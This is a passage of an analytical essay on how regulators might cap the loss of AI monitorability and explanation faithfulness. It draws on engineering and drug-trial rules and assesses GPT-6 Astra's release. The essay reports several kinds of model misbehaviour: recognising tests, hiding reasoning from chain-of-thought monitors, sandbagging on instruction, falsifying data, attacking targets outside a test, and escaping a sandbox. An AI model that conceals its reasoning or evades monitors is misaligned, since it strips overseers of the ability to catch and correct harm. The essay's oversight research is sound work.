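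The CPSC also expected people to disable the control if they had to restart the engine by hand every time they let go, so it required mowers to be easier to restart. An AI monitor with too many false alarms gives people the same reason to turn it off.

The test is less demanding for manufacturers than ALARP, because a safeguard's cost doesn't have to be grossly disproportionate to its benefit before they can leave it out. It also requires the regulator to produce evidence of injuries. The CPSC had plenty of evidence for the blade control, but a regulator trying to limit the loss of faithfulness in AI explanations would have hardly any, and might end up in the same position as the CPSC did with the discharge chute.

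European authorities use a more explicit method, set out in the EU's 2019 guidelines for assessing dangerous products. They describe how an injury could happen, multiply the probabilities of the steps and look up the result in a grid. If the injury could be fatal, the risk is "serious" when its probability over the product's life is above 1 in 10,000, "high" above 1 in 100,000, "medium" above 1 in a million and "low" below that. If the injury would need only first aid, the risk is never "serious", however likely the injury is.

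The grid also applies to warning devices. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 smoke alarms will face a dangerous fire at night, that 1 in 20 alarms fail to sound, and that 1 in 10 people who get no warning die. The chance of a death is then 1 in 200,000 per alarm, a medium risk. If ten times as many alarms failed, or half of them, the chance would be 1 in 20,000, which is one level higher, a high risk. In a building a tenth as likely to catch fire, an alarm could fail ten times as often and the risk would stay at the same level.

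### Rules that AI regulators could borrow

Several of these industries arrived at similar rules for very different machines. The numbers for the payments service below are only illustrative.

| Rule | Precedents | Possible version for the payments service |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes require better detection | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, the EU grid | The monitor must catch 90% of harmful transfers under $1,000 and 99% of those over $100,000 |
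| A broken safeguard has a repair deadline | Minimum equipment lists, Regulatory Guide 1.177 | The agent stops if the monitor is down for more than 19 hours |
| Other measures can make up for a loss, but only if they are new | Regulatory Guide 1.177 | A new fraud check counts, but the existing one doesn't |
| Small losses count towards a total | Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Every update uses up part of a fixed allowance for added harm |

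The cumulative allowance seems the most urgent of these for AI, because developers update their models so often. A nuclear operator may request a few changes a year, each after months of engineering. An AI company can change a model, its compression, its monitor and how much the model reasons in the same week, perhaps with a different team making each change. Unless someone adds up the losses, each team could stay within its own limit while the company exceeds its total.

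### Where the comparison with machines fails

Engineers can calculate diagnostic coverage because hardware often fails at random and at known rates. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes random hardware failures as statistically predictable, though *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls the usual assumption of a constant failure rate a "useful approximation". According to *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro*, coverage estimates can draw on industry failure rates, statistics from products in use or expert judgement. AI developers have few statistics of the first two kinds, so they would depend heavily on expert judgement.

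Random failures also tend to happen at different times. If one of the 10,000 gas detectors gets stuck, the other 9,999 usually keep working. But 10,000 copies of a model have the same weights, so if one copy hides a certain kind of fraud from the monitor, the others will probably hide it too in the same circumstances.

Engineering standards treat such shared flaws differently from random hardware faults. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure targets for the hardware faults, but for software it relies mainly on design and testing requirements. iTeh Standards' *EN 61508-6:2010* (2010) gives worked examples of applying the software tables at SIL 2 and SIL 3. A developer that reports 99 percent detection can't claim to have met the hardware standard's 99 percent, because the two figures describe different kinds of failure.

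Unlike a gas detector, a model may also behave differently when somebody is watching. It can sometimes recognise a test, or learn to conceal what it does, like the cheating coding model that Anwar and colleagues tried to repair.

Suppose the payments monitor catches 95 percent of harmful cases in tests. In actual use, the agent conceals its behaviour in a tenth of harmful cases, and the monitor catches only 10 percent of those. The true detection rate is then

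0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5 percent

The service would miss 13.5 cases a month instead of 5. Running more of the same tests would make the 95 percent figure more precise but no more accurate.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and AI developers can do something similar by testing models on tasks that look like normal work and comparing the results with records from actual use.

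The nuclear power rules hold up better than the hardware metrics because the NRC designed them partly for failures that nobody has thought of. It accepts that its calculations omit some risks, including the effects of how well an organisation performs, which is one reason it insists on defence in depth whatever the calculated risk. When the effects of a change are uncertain, it also expects the change to be phased in more slowly, followed by monitoring that can reveal a decline long before it endangers the public.

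The payments company could follow this advice by giving the cheaper agent 5 percent of its tasks at first. That would limit the damage, but the company wouldn't quickly learn how much detection had suffered. At the original rate of misbehaviour, the agent would produce only 5 harmful cases a month, and the monitor would miss one about every two months, compared with one every four months for the present agent. Telling those rates apart would take years of ordinary use, so the company would have to rely on planted cases realistic enough that the agent treats them as real work.

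## How can a developer show that a loss stays within the limit?

Finding no significant difference between a cheaper model and the original is weak evidence that the loss is small, because a test with few enough cases will usually miss a real difference. Developers often defend cheaper models with this kind of evidence. Suppose a hospital's current model gives faithful explanations in 90 percent of cases and a cheaper version does so in 84 percent. If the hospital tests each version on 100 separate cases, a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level will miss this 6-point loss about 65 percent of the time.

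*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) works through an upgrade whose true loss is four times the permitted amount. If the developer releases it unless a test proves excessive harm, the upgrade gets through 56 percent of the time. If the developer releases it only when a test shows that the loss is within the limit, it gets through about once in 1,200 attempts. (Both figures assume a fairly imprecise test.)

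Most published claims about compression don't meet the stricter standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and none stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the developer must produce enough evidence to reject it. The developer measures the loss and calculates a confidence interval, which is the range of true losses reasonably compatible with the data. The new version passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a one-sided error rate of 5 percent, a version whose true loss equals the margin will pass only about 5 percent of the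 time.

This test can disagree with an ordinary significance test in both directions. Suppose the margin is 3 points. A measured loss of zero with an interval from −5 to 5 isn't a significant difference, but the version fails because the interval includes losses above 3. A measured loss of 1 with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8 is a significant difference, but the version passes because the whole interval is below 3. Running too few cases hurts the developer's chances under this test, whereas it helps them under a significance test.

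### Choosing the margin

Drug companies use these tests when a placebo trial would be unethical. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the usual procedure, which is to estimate the established drug's benefit over a placebo, decide how much of that benefit a new drug must keep, and check the confidence interval against the resulting margin.

One of its examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials suggested that the established drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. The FDA cautiously used the lower figure and decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. A trial ruled out an increase of that size in the death rate compared with streptokinase, and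 reteplase went on sale.

The payments company could do the same for its monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful cases when it reads the agent's reasoning and 75 percent from actions alone. The reasoning adds 20 points, or perhaps 16 by a cautious estimate. If the company wants to keep three-quarters of those 16 points, the margin is 4 points.

But the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that keeping a fraction of the benefit isn't enough to justify a margin. If the benefit is large, losing even a modest fraction of it may do unacceptable harm. In the payments service, each lost point of detection adds $20,000 of harm a month, so the $60,000 saving offsets only 3 points. The company should use the smaller of the two margins, or an even smaller one if it has to show that the saving greatly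 exceeds the harm.

The comparison with nothing also checks whether the test is meaningful. If the established drug didn't work in a particular trial, a new drug that matched it could be equally useless. Similarly, new explanations could match the old ones only because neither helped doctors catch errors. Drug researchers often can't check this within the trial, because they would have to withhold treatment from sick people. AI developers usually can, by running the monitor without the reasoning, or showing doctors simulated cases without explanations, and seeing whether performance falls.

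The two agencies disagree about whether other advantages justify a wider margin. The FDA may accept one if the new drug is safer or easier to tolerate. EMA's draft would let regulators consider such advantages once a trial has demonstrated them, but wouldn't let a company plan a trial with a wider margin based on assumed advantages. EMA's position seems right for AI too, though a deployer can often measure its savings under a realistic workload before testing for faithfulness.

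The EMA also rejects choosing a margin just because an affordable trial could meet it. The FDA is more pragmatic. It acknowledges that heart-disease trials often require a new drug to keep only half of the old one's benefit, because a stricter test would need too many patients. AI developers have less excuse for a lenient margin, because running another thousand test cases is much cheaper than recruiting another thousand patients.

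### The rule for generic drugs

A generic drug has to be neither much weaker nor much stronger than the original. Its manufacturer measures how much of each product reaches the blood, both in total and at the peak, and calculates the ratio of the averages. Under the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), the 90 percent confidence interval for each ratio normally has to lie between 80 and 125 percent. (The upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.8, so it makes no difference which product goes on top of the ratio.)

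The whole interval has to fit within the limits, so a generic that really delivered 20 percent less of the drug would fail about 95 percent of the time.

AI developers shouldn't copy the numbers in the bioequivalence range. The range rests on a clinical judgement about drugs, according to the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022 draft, finalised in 2026). Its lower limit of 80 percent would allow a 95 percent detection rate to fall to 76 percent, raising the share of missed cases from 5 to 24 percent.

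The FDA's rules for drugs that can be dangerous when the dose is slightly off are more useful. A generic version must meet an additional limit based on how much the original varies within the same person, and must not itself vary much more than the original. A high-stakes AI model could face similar limits on its average loss of faithfulness and on how much its answers vary between runs.

### How many cases are enough?

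Suppose the hospital's present model gives faithful explanations in 90 percent of cases, the margin is 3 points and the one-sided error rate is 5 percent. The hospital also wants 80 percent power, meaning that a cheaper version with no real loss should pass 80 percent of the time. If it tests each version on a separate set of cases, it needs

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,237 cases per version

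The 1.645 comes from the error rate and the 0.842 from the power. The next term measures how much the two results vary by chance. The formula then divides by the margin squared, so halving the margin quadruples the number of cases.

| Test | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Separate cases, 3-point margin, no real loss | 1,237 per version |
| Separate cases, 3-point margin, real loss of 1 point | About 2,900 per version |
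| Separate cases, 1-point margin, no real loss | About 11,100 per version |
| Same cases for both versions, which differ on 10% of them | 687 |
| Same cases for both versions, which differ on 5% of them | 344 |

The FDA's usual error rate for drugs is 2.5 percent, which would raise the first figure to 1,570.

Testing both versions on the same cases requires fewer cases, because in most of them both explanations are faithful or neither is, and those cases don't affect the difference between the versions. For this design, replace 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 in the formula with the share of cases in which only one explanation is faithful.

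Suppose the two versions differ on 69 of the 687 cases. If the cheaper version is worse on 36 and better on 33, the measured loss is 0.4 points, the interval extends to 2.4 points, and the version passes. If it is worse on 40 and better on 29, the measured loss is 1.6 points, the interval extends to 3.6 points, and it fails.

Developers have to measure the share of cases in which the two models' results differ, because similar overall scores don't reveal it. Across the 1,707 accuracy comparisons Singh examined, the share of individual results that changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical overall scores, the two models still got different questions right. In Wang and colleagues' quantization study, about 13 percent of explanations changed from faithful to unfaithful or the reverse. At that rate, a 3-point margin requires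 about 900 cases.

Measuring rare misbehaviour takes far more tasks. If an agent does something harmful in 1 task in 10,000, a company needs about 495,000 tasks per version to show that the rate hasn't risen by half. Someone also has to determine whether the agent did harm in each task.

A detection rate is easier to test, but only harmful cases count toward the sample. With a baseline of 95 percent and a 3-point margin, the company needs about 650 harmful cases per version. Existing monitorability tests sometimes yield fewer than 20 usable cases, and the payments service would need more than six months of traffic to produce 650. Staging cases is much quicker, but staged cases don't show how often the agent misbehaves in ordinary use. Giving both agents the same tasks may not reduce the number of cases needed by much, since the agents may misbehave on different tasks.

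### Bad tests make models look alike

Sloppy work in a drug trial tends to hide differences between the treatments. This gives a company a strong reason to be careful when it is trying to prove that its drug is better, but in a non-inferiority trial, hiding a difference helps the company pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent.

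An AI test can understate a loss if the server sends some requests to the wrong version or if the grader makes mistakes. If a grader mislabels a random 20 percent of explanations, a real loss of 5 points looks like a loss of 3.

The scoring rule can also change the result. When Singh changed only the software that extracted a model's answers from its output, the model's measured accuracy on maths problems rose from 23 to 57 percent. The developer should therefore settle on the rule before seeing any results. It should also test a version of the model that it has deliberately made much less faithful. If that version passes, the test isn't sensitive enough to show that any other version is within the limit.

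This problem is more serious when models can detect tests. If both versions write unusually clear reasoning whenever they detect a test, the measured loss may be close to zero even if they differ greatly in real use. Developers should therefore disguise some of the test cases as ordinary work and, if the loss is larger on those cases, use that result to judge the cheaper version.

### Decline across releases

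Small losses add up when a developer compares each release only with the last. Five releases that each lose 3 points take faithfulness from 90 to 75 percent, which makes unfaithful explanations two and a half times as common. A proper test with a 3-point limit would usually catch a loss of exactly 3 points, but with enough cases it will reliably pass a release that loses 2.9 points, and five such releases lose 14.5 points in total.

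Medical researchers call this biocreep. Even a single round of testing may not screen out many inferior treatments. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) reports simulations based on the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials. In one scenario, 69 percent of the new treatments were worse than the old ones, as were 52 percent of those that passed.

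The first release, at 87 percent, would use up the whole 3-point margin against a fixed baseline, and the second, at 84 percent, would fail. The developer has to keep the original model and rerun it alongside each new one, because an old score isn't comparable if the test cases or graders have changed.

The developer may eventually need a new baseline, for example because the original can't do the new tasks. A floor then limits how far scores can fall from the new baseline. If the floor is 85 percent and the new baseline is 87, the next release can fall by at most 2 points, even if the margin allows more. The developer also needs a confidence interval to show that the true rate is above the floor. On 687 cases, a measured score of 88 percent is enough to show this, but 87 is slightly too low.

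### Subgroups and exact configurations

A model can pass an overall margin despite a large loss for a small group. If faithfulness falls by 20 points for a tenth of the patients and stays the same for everyone else, the average loss is 2 points, which is within a 3-point margin. The hospital should apply the margin to each important group, such as patients with rare diseases, and choose the groups before it sees the results.

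If ten groups each need 687 cases, the hospital needs 6,870 in total. Even then, a version with no real loss in any group would pass all ten tests only about 11 percent of the time, because it has an 80 percent chance of passing each one (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). To raise the chance of passing all ten to 80 percent, the hospital needs about 1,490 cases per group. If it can't find that many for a group, it can keep the present model for that group and use the cheaper one for the others.

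The limit also has to apply to the worst configuration a deployer uses, because even small choices can matter. When Singh changed only the sample text that GPTQ and AWQ use to quantize a model, the ranking of the two techniques by accuracy flipped in 5 of 8 comparisons. If a company uses a 4-bit model at busy times and an 8-bit model at night, both have to pass when tested with the software and reasoning settings that customers will get.

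### Checks after release

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to check whether an update changes only what its developer intended. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can change it later without being detected. The developer then runs the old and new models on the same live traffic and counts the decisions that change outside the declared area. The developer doesn't need to know which decisions are correct to do this.

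The statistical method stays valid however often the developer checks the results. With an ordinary test, a developer that checks every day and stops as soon as the result looks good is much more likely to pass a bad update.

In their experiments, a medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points but changed 9.9 percent of the decisions there. An accuracy check would have missed those changes. For compression, the declared area would be empty, since compression isn't meant to change a model's answers. If many decisions changed, the developer would have good reason to retest the explanations, but unchanged decisions wouldn't prove that the explanations were still faithful.

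The method doesn't work on open-ended chat. Grouping requests differently on the server changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of an unchanged model's responses, and no update passed. Developers should therefore also compare the original model with itself to learn how much variation to expect. They should repeat the faithfulness test regularly on recent cases.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

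Makers of AI medical devices can already get approval for changes they haven't made yet. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to propose such changes in a plan submitted with the application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. Once the plan is approved, the company doesn't need a new application for each significant change it covers, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

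A plan for the hospital's diagnostic model might allow 4-bit and 8-bit quantization by named techniques but no retraining. It would specify the baseline, margin, floor, patient groups and scoring rule. The impact assessment would estimate how many more wrong diagnoses doctors would miss if a new version's loss equaled the full margin. If a version failed, the hospital would keep the current one. Any change outside the plan would need a separate review.

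This arrangement suits AI because developers can update their models quickly without setting a new limit each time. But it leaves the testing to a developer that wants to pass and can try many compressed versions of its model. If it makes 20 versions that each really lose 3 points and tests each on fresh cases, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass by luck. The plan should therefore require the developer to report every version it tested and to retest the version it chooses on new cases. The FDA similarly requires generic drug applicants to submit all their bioequivalence studies of the same formulation, including the ones that failed.

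## What have AI developers accepted so far?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, although its own tests had found it substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. The company published the results and its reasons, so the release is a good record of how one developer decided that a loss was acceptable. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and argued that better behaviour and more monitoring made up for the loss. It did not state a minimum monitorability score for Astra.

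### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares Astra with Sol on Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests. Astra generally scored lower than Sol when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, whether or not the monitor could also see its actions. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers.

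Only part of that last gain is real. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. But in another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher only because it hid them less skilfully.

Most of the loss came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol, and more often writing nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap between the models narrowed as the chains got longer. But customers choose an effort setting, not a length, and at medium effort Astra writes much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. A limit should apply to the settings people use, so the medium-effort comparison is more relevant. The equal-length comparison is still useful because it suggests that a deployer could recover much of the loss by paying for longer reasoning.

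Longer reasoning didn't help everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. A monitor reading that reasoning would have had trouble spotting the influence. (Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a doctor who read only the answers would have been better informed than before.)

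OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control what it writes while it reasons. The test pairs ordinary questions with instructions about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer.

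Writing about a mug is harmless, but a model with this much control over its reasoning might also be able to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, and said this kind of control was one thing that could change that.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar rise with its own test, from 48 percent for Sol to 93 percent for Astra. It also measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. Astra could solve half of the problems at a difficulty of about 31 minutes, up from less than 4 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

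Finally, OpenAI told the models to misbehave and hide it. When Astra was told to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal this, a monitor designed to catch such behaviour missed most cases, though it caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra ever did this without being told to, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Monitors that could see actions did much better at catching sabotage, but OpenAI's working system sometimes gave an attempt too low a priority to alert security staff immediately.

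### The case for release

OpenAI mainly argued that Astra misbehaves less, so there is less for a monitor to miss. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and used its monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, a fall of 53 percent. With so few cases, the true fall could be from about 30 to 69 percent.

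The harm formula shows how much lost detection this drop in misbehaviour would offset. Suppose the monitor catches 95 percent of Sol's serious misbehaviour. The 73 flags then correspond to about 77 real cases, of which the monitor missed 4. If it catches 90 percent of Astra's, the 34 flags correspond to about 38 real cases, and it also missed 4. In this example, halving the misbehaviour offsets a 5-percentage-point fall in detection. If detection fell to 80 percent, the monitor would miss 8 or 9 cases, and Astra would be worse than Sol even though it misbehaves less.

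Resistance to planted instructions improved much more. In OpenAI's tests, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent with Astra. If a monitor had caught 95 percent of the earlier successful attacks, 0.19 percent of all attacks would have got past both the model and the monitor. Astra without a monitor does almost as well, at 0.21 percent.

This is a strong argument for a company that runs a payments agent, because planted instructions are one of its main risks. But attackers with new ideas would probably succeed against Astra more often than the tests indicate, because OpenAI used the same automated attack system in training and in the tests.

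OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also cites new monitoring. The company already monitored its employees' coding agents and many of its training runs. It now also monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Wider coverage can outweigh a lower detection rate, since a monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehaviour on every task catches far more than one that catches 95 percent on half of them.

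American nuclear regulators let an operator count a compensating measure only if it is new. This monitor was new, but it reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, so the loss of monitorability it is meant to compensate for also makes it less effective.

Customers can't easily monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI gives them summaries of the reasoning, but AISI found that up to 80 percent of these were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A payments company that builds its agent on Astra therefore depends heavily on a monitor that it doesn't run. OpenAI has released most of the datasets and the scoring code for the monitorability tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which lets other developers report comparable results. But someone without access to the full chain of thought can't use the tests to measure how much it reveals.

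Finally, OpenAI argued that it had found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning about one thing in ordinary text about another. To test this, it told Astra to solve hard maths problems secretly during coding tasks. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI inferred that the danger is largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

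That limit is reassuring only if Astra can do little without writing, and AISI's result suggests that it can do much more than before. Some critics have also pointed out that a model could write down the innocent parts of a harmful plan and leave out only the incriminating part. The maths test wouldn't reveal this, because the monitor was looking for any reasoning about an irrelevant maths problem, and none of that reasoning could look innocent.

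### Is Astra better behaved or harder to catch?

Fewer flags can mean that a model misbehaves less or that the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour. The replayed coding tasks can't fully separate these explanations, because OpenAI counted the misbehaviour with its own monitor. But lower detection alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop in flags. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor's detection rate would have had to fall from 95 to about 44 percent. Many of the serious cases also involve visible actions, which are no harder for monitors to read in Astra than in Sol.

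A greater problem is that Astra may have recognised the tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness. But OpenAI identified those tasks by reading the chain of thought, and Astra writes down less of its thinking, so OpenAI may have missed some.

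Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task in which Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its real behaviour, good or bad, because the tests lasted only three days and Astra said in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting, that it was being evaluated.

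AISI tested Astra on difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Here too, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. AISI also ran out of time to test how well monitors detect misbehaviour when Astra works as an agent, the use where monitoring matters most.

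Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of these limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in all settings.

OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring because the model behaves better, but part of its evidence for the better behaviour comes from monitoring. The harder a model is to monitor, the less reason its developer has to trust that evidence. Tests that check outcomes directly, such as whether an attack succeeded or a data label was false, avoid this problem unless the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

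The tradeoff looks good for the everyday failures that most customers worry about, such as planted instructions and careless deletions. The case for it is much weaker when a model deliberately deceives its developer. Astra's results against monitors were worst for that kind of failure, and its good behaviour in tests is the weakest evidence there.

### The dispute over looping

Days before the release, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly as a looped transformer. Many of the critics were reacting to this report and had not yet seen the test results.

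Kahn collected several reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now works on AI standards, wrote that if the report was true, the company appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design potentially reckless.

It is hard to find a red line in the 2025 paper that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote with Korbak and colleagues. They accepted that a developer might give up a little monitorability for dramatically better behaviour. Astra fits that description rather poorly. OpenAI called its loss of chain-of-thought monitorability substantial, and serious flags in the replayed tasks fell by only about half.

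Wildeford's better argument was that chains of thought help people investigate incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wildeford noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened. A calculation based only on detection rates leaves out this benefit. Monitoring a model's actions can stop an attack, but preventing the next one also requires knowing why the model attacked.

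Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, worried more that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Several experts told Kahn they feared the precedent more than Astra itself.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI had deliberately limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He also wrote on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, ordinary growth in model size could explain the difference without looping. At the rate Redwood Research estimates, opaque serial depth would double in about three and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and Astra.

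This reply does not resolve the critics' concern about the future, because a developer can add loops more easily than it can train a model with more layers. But extra loops bring diminishing returns, so companies may have little reason to use many of them.

### Did capability or design cause the loss?

OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability mainly to greater capability. The cause matters because it determines what alternatives the company had. If looping caused the loss, OpenAI could have released a similar model without looping and paid more to run it. A different architecture would have helped very little if capability was the cause, and the main alternatives were longer reasoning, better monitoring or a delayed release.

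The company said it was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Unlike in earlier models, this control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. It also rose with the model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that developers' ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and he listed several causes. Models are getting smarter without written reasoning and better at manipulating their own reasoning. They also increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep training from affecting the reasoning itself.

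A larger study by Pachocki and colleagues in November found a somewhat bigger role for architecture. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as do base models that predict text better. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's earlier statement, which was about control. They don't show how much looping contributed to Astra's ability to solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

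The best test would compare two versions of Astra that differ only in whether they loop, trained on the same data with about the same computing power. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but without such a comparison it is hard for anyone outside the company to check. If true, it is also bad news, because a company can abandon a design that harms monitorability but is unlikely to stop making its models more capable.

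### Losses by accident

Developers can also reduce monitorability by mistake if they let the grader that scores a model's work in reinforcement learning see the model's chain of thought. The model may then learn to leave out whatever would lower its score, as Anwar and colleagues' cheating coding model did.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected their monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined that conclusion. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the risk. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic has disclosed a similar accident.

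OpenAI had already trained the models when it had to decide whether the loss was tolerable. A company in that position has a strong incentive to find that little has changed. A developer can check whether its tests are sensitive enough by deliberately grading a small model's chains of thought at several intensities and seeing how much grading it takes before the tests detect a change.

For Astra, OpenAI said it was "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of this kind. Indirect pressure is still possible, because graders see the messages a model sends to people and other agents, and a habit of careful wording learned there could spread to its private reasoning.

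### A limit without a number

With Astra, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The promise specifies no number, test or baseline. The word "further" suggests that OpenAI will measure from Astra onwards, so the loss since Sol would no longer count. The promise also allows OpenAI to move the baseline again with the next release.

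The exception is reasonable in principle, because a company with a better way to verify behaviour would need the chain of thought less. But OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a new method was good enough.

OpenAI is much more specific about dangerous capabilities. The same system card has numerical thresholds for its biology tests, mostly based on how well human experts do. On a set of virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31 percent, close to the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored about 56 percent. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers in these tests, so a model that declines to help doesn't look less capable than it is.

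The monitorability tests have no comparable rule. When a test produces too few usable cases, OpenAI treats the result as unreliable and doesn't report it. Omitting the result is sensible for a chart, but a limit would need a rule for missing results. Otherwise, a model could pass because nobody had measured it properly. A limit is also harder to set for monitorability because there is no obvious reference point like an expert's score. A developer would have to start from the amount of undetected harm it is willing to tolerate.

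OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's general rule for releases. Once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. At the "Critical" level, which Astra reached in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Greater capability triggers these requirements. A fall in monitorability matters if it makes the safeguards insufficient, and OpenAI's leaders judge whether it does.

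OpenAI has since added more requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says a framework is still in preparation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now assesses monitorability during training and before release. A model must also undergo alignment and monitorability tests before employees can use it outside an isolated environment. If the evidence falls short of its standard, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

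| OpenAI's commitment | What triggers action | Type of limit on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | A High or Critical level of dangerous capability | None in the release rule itself, which requires sufficient safeguards |
| Astra system card, 3 September 2026 | Further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" | A margin or floor, with no number |
| Safety-case guidelines, 28 September 2026 | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | A written safety argument, with the framework still in preparation |
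| *Managing frontier AI risk*, 18 November 2026 | Evidence below the company's standard | A test before wider use |

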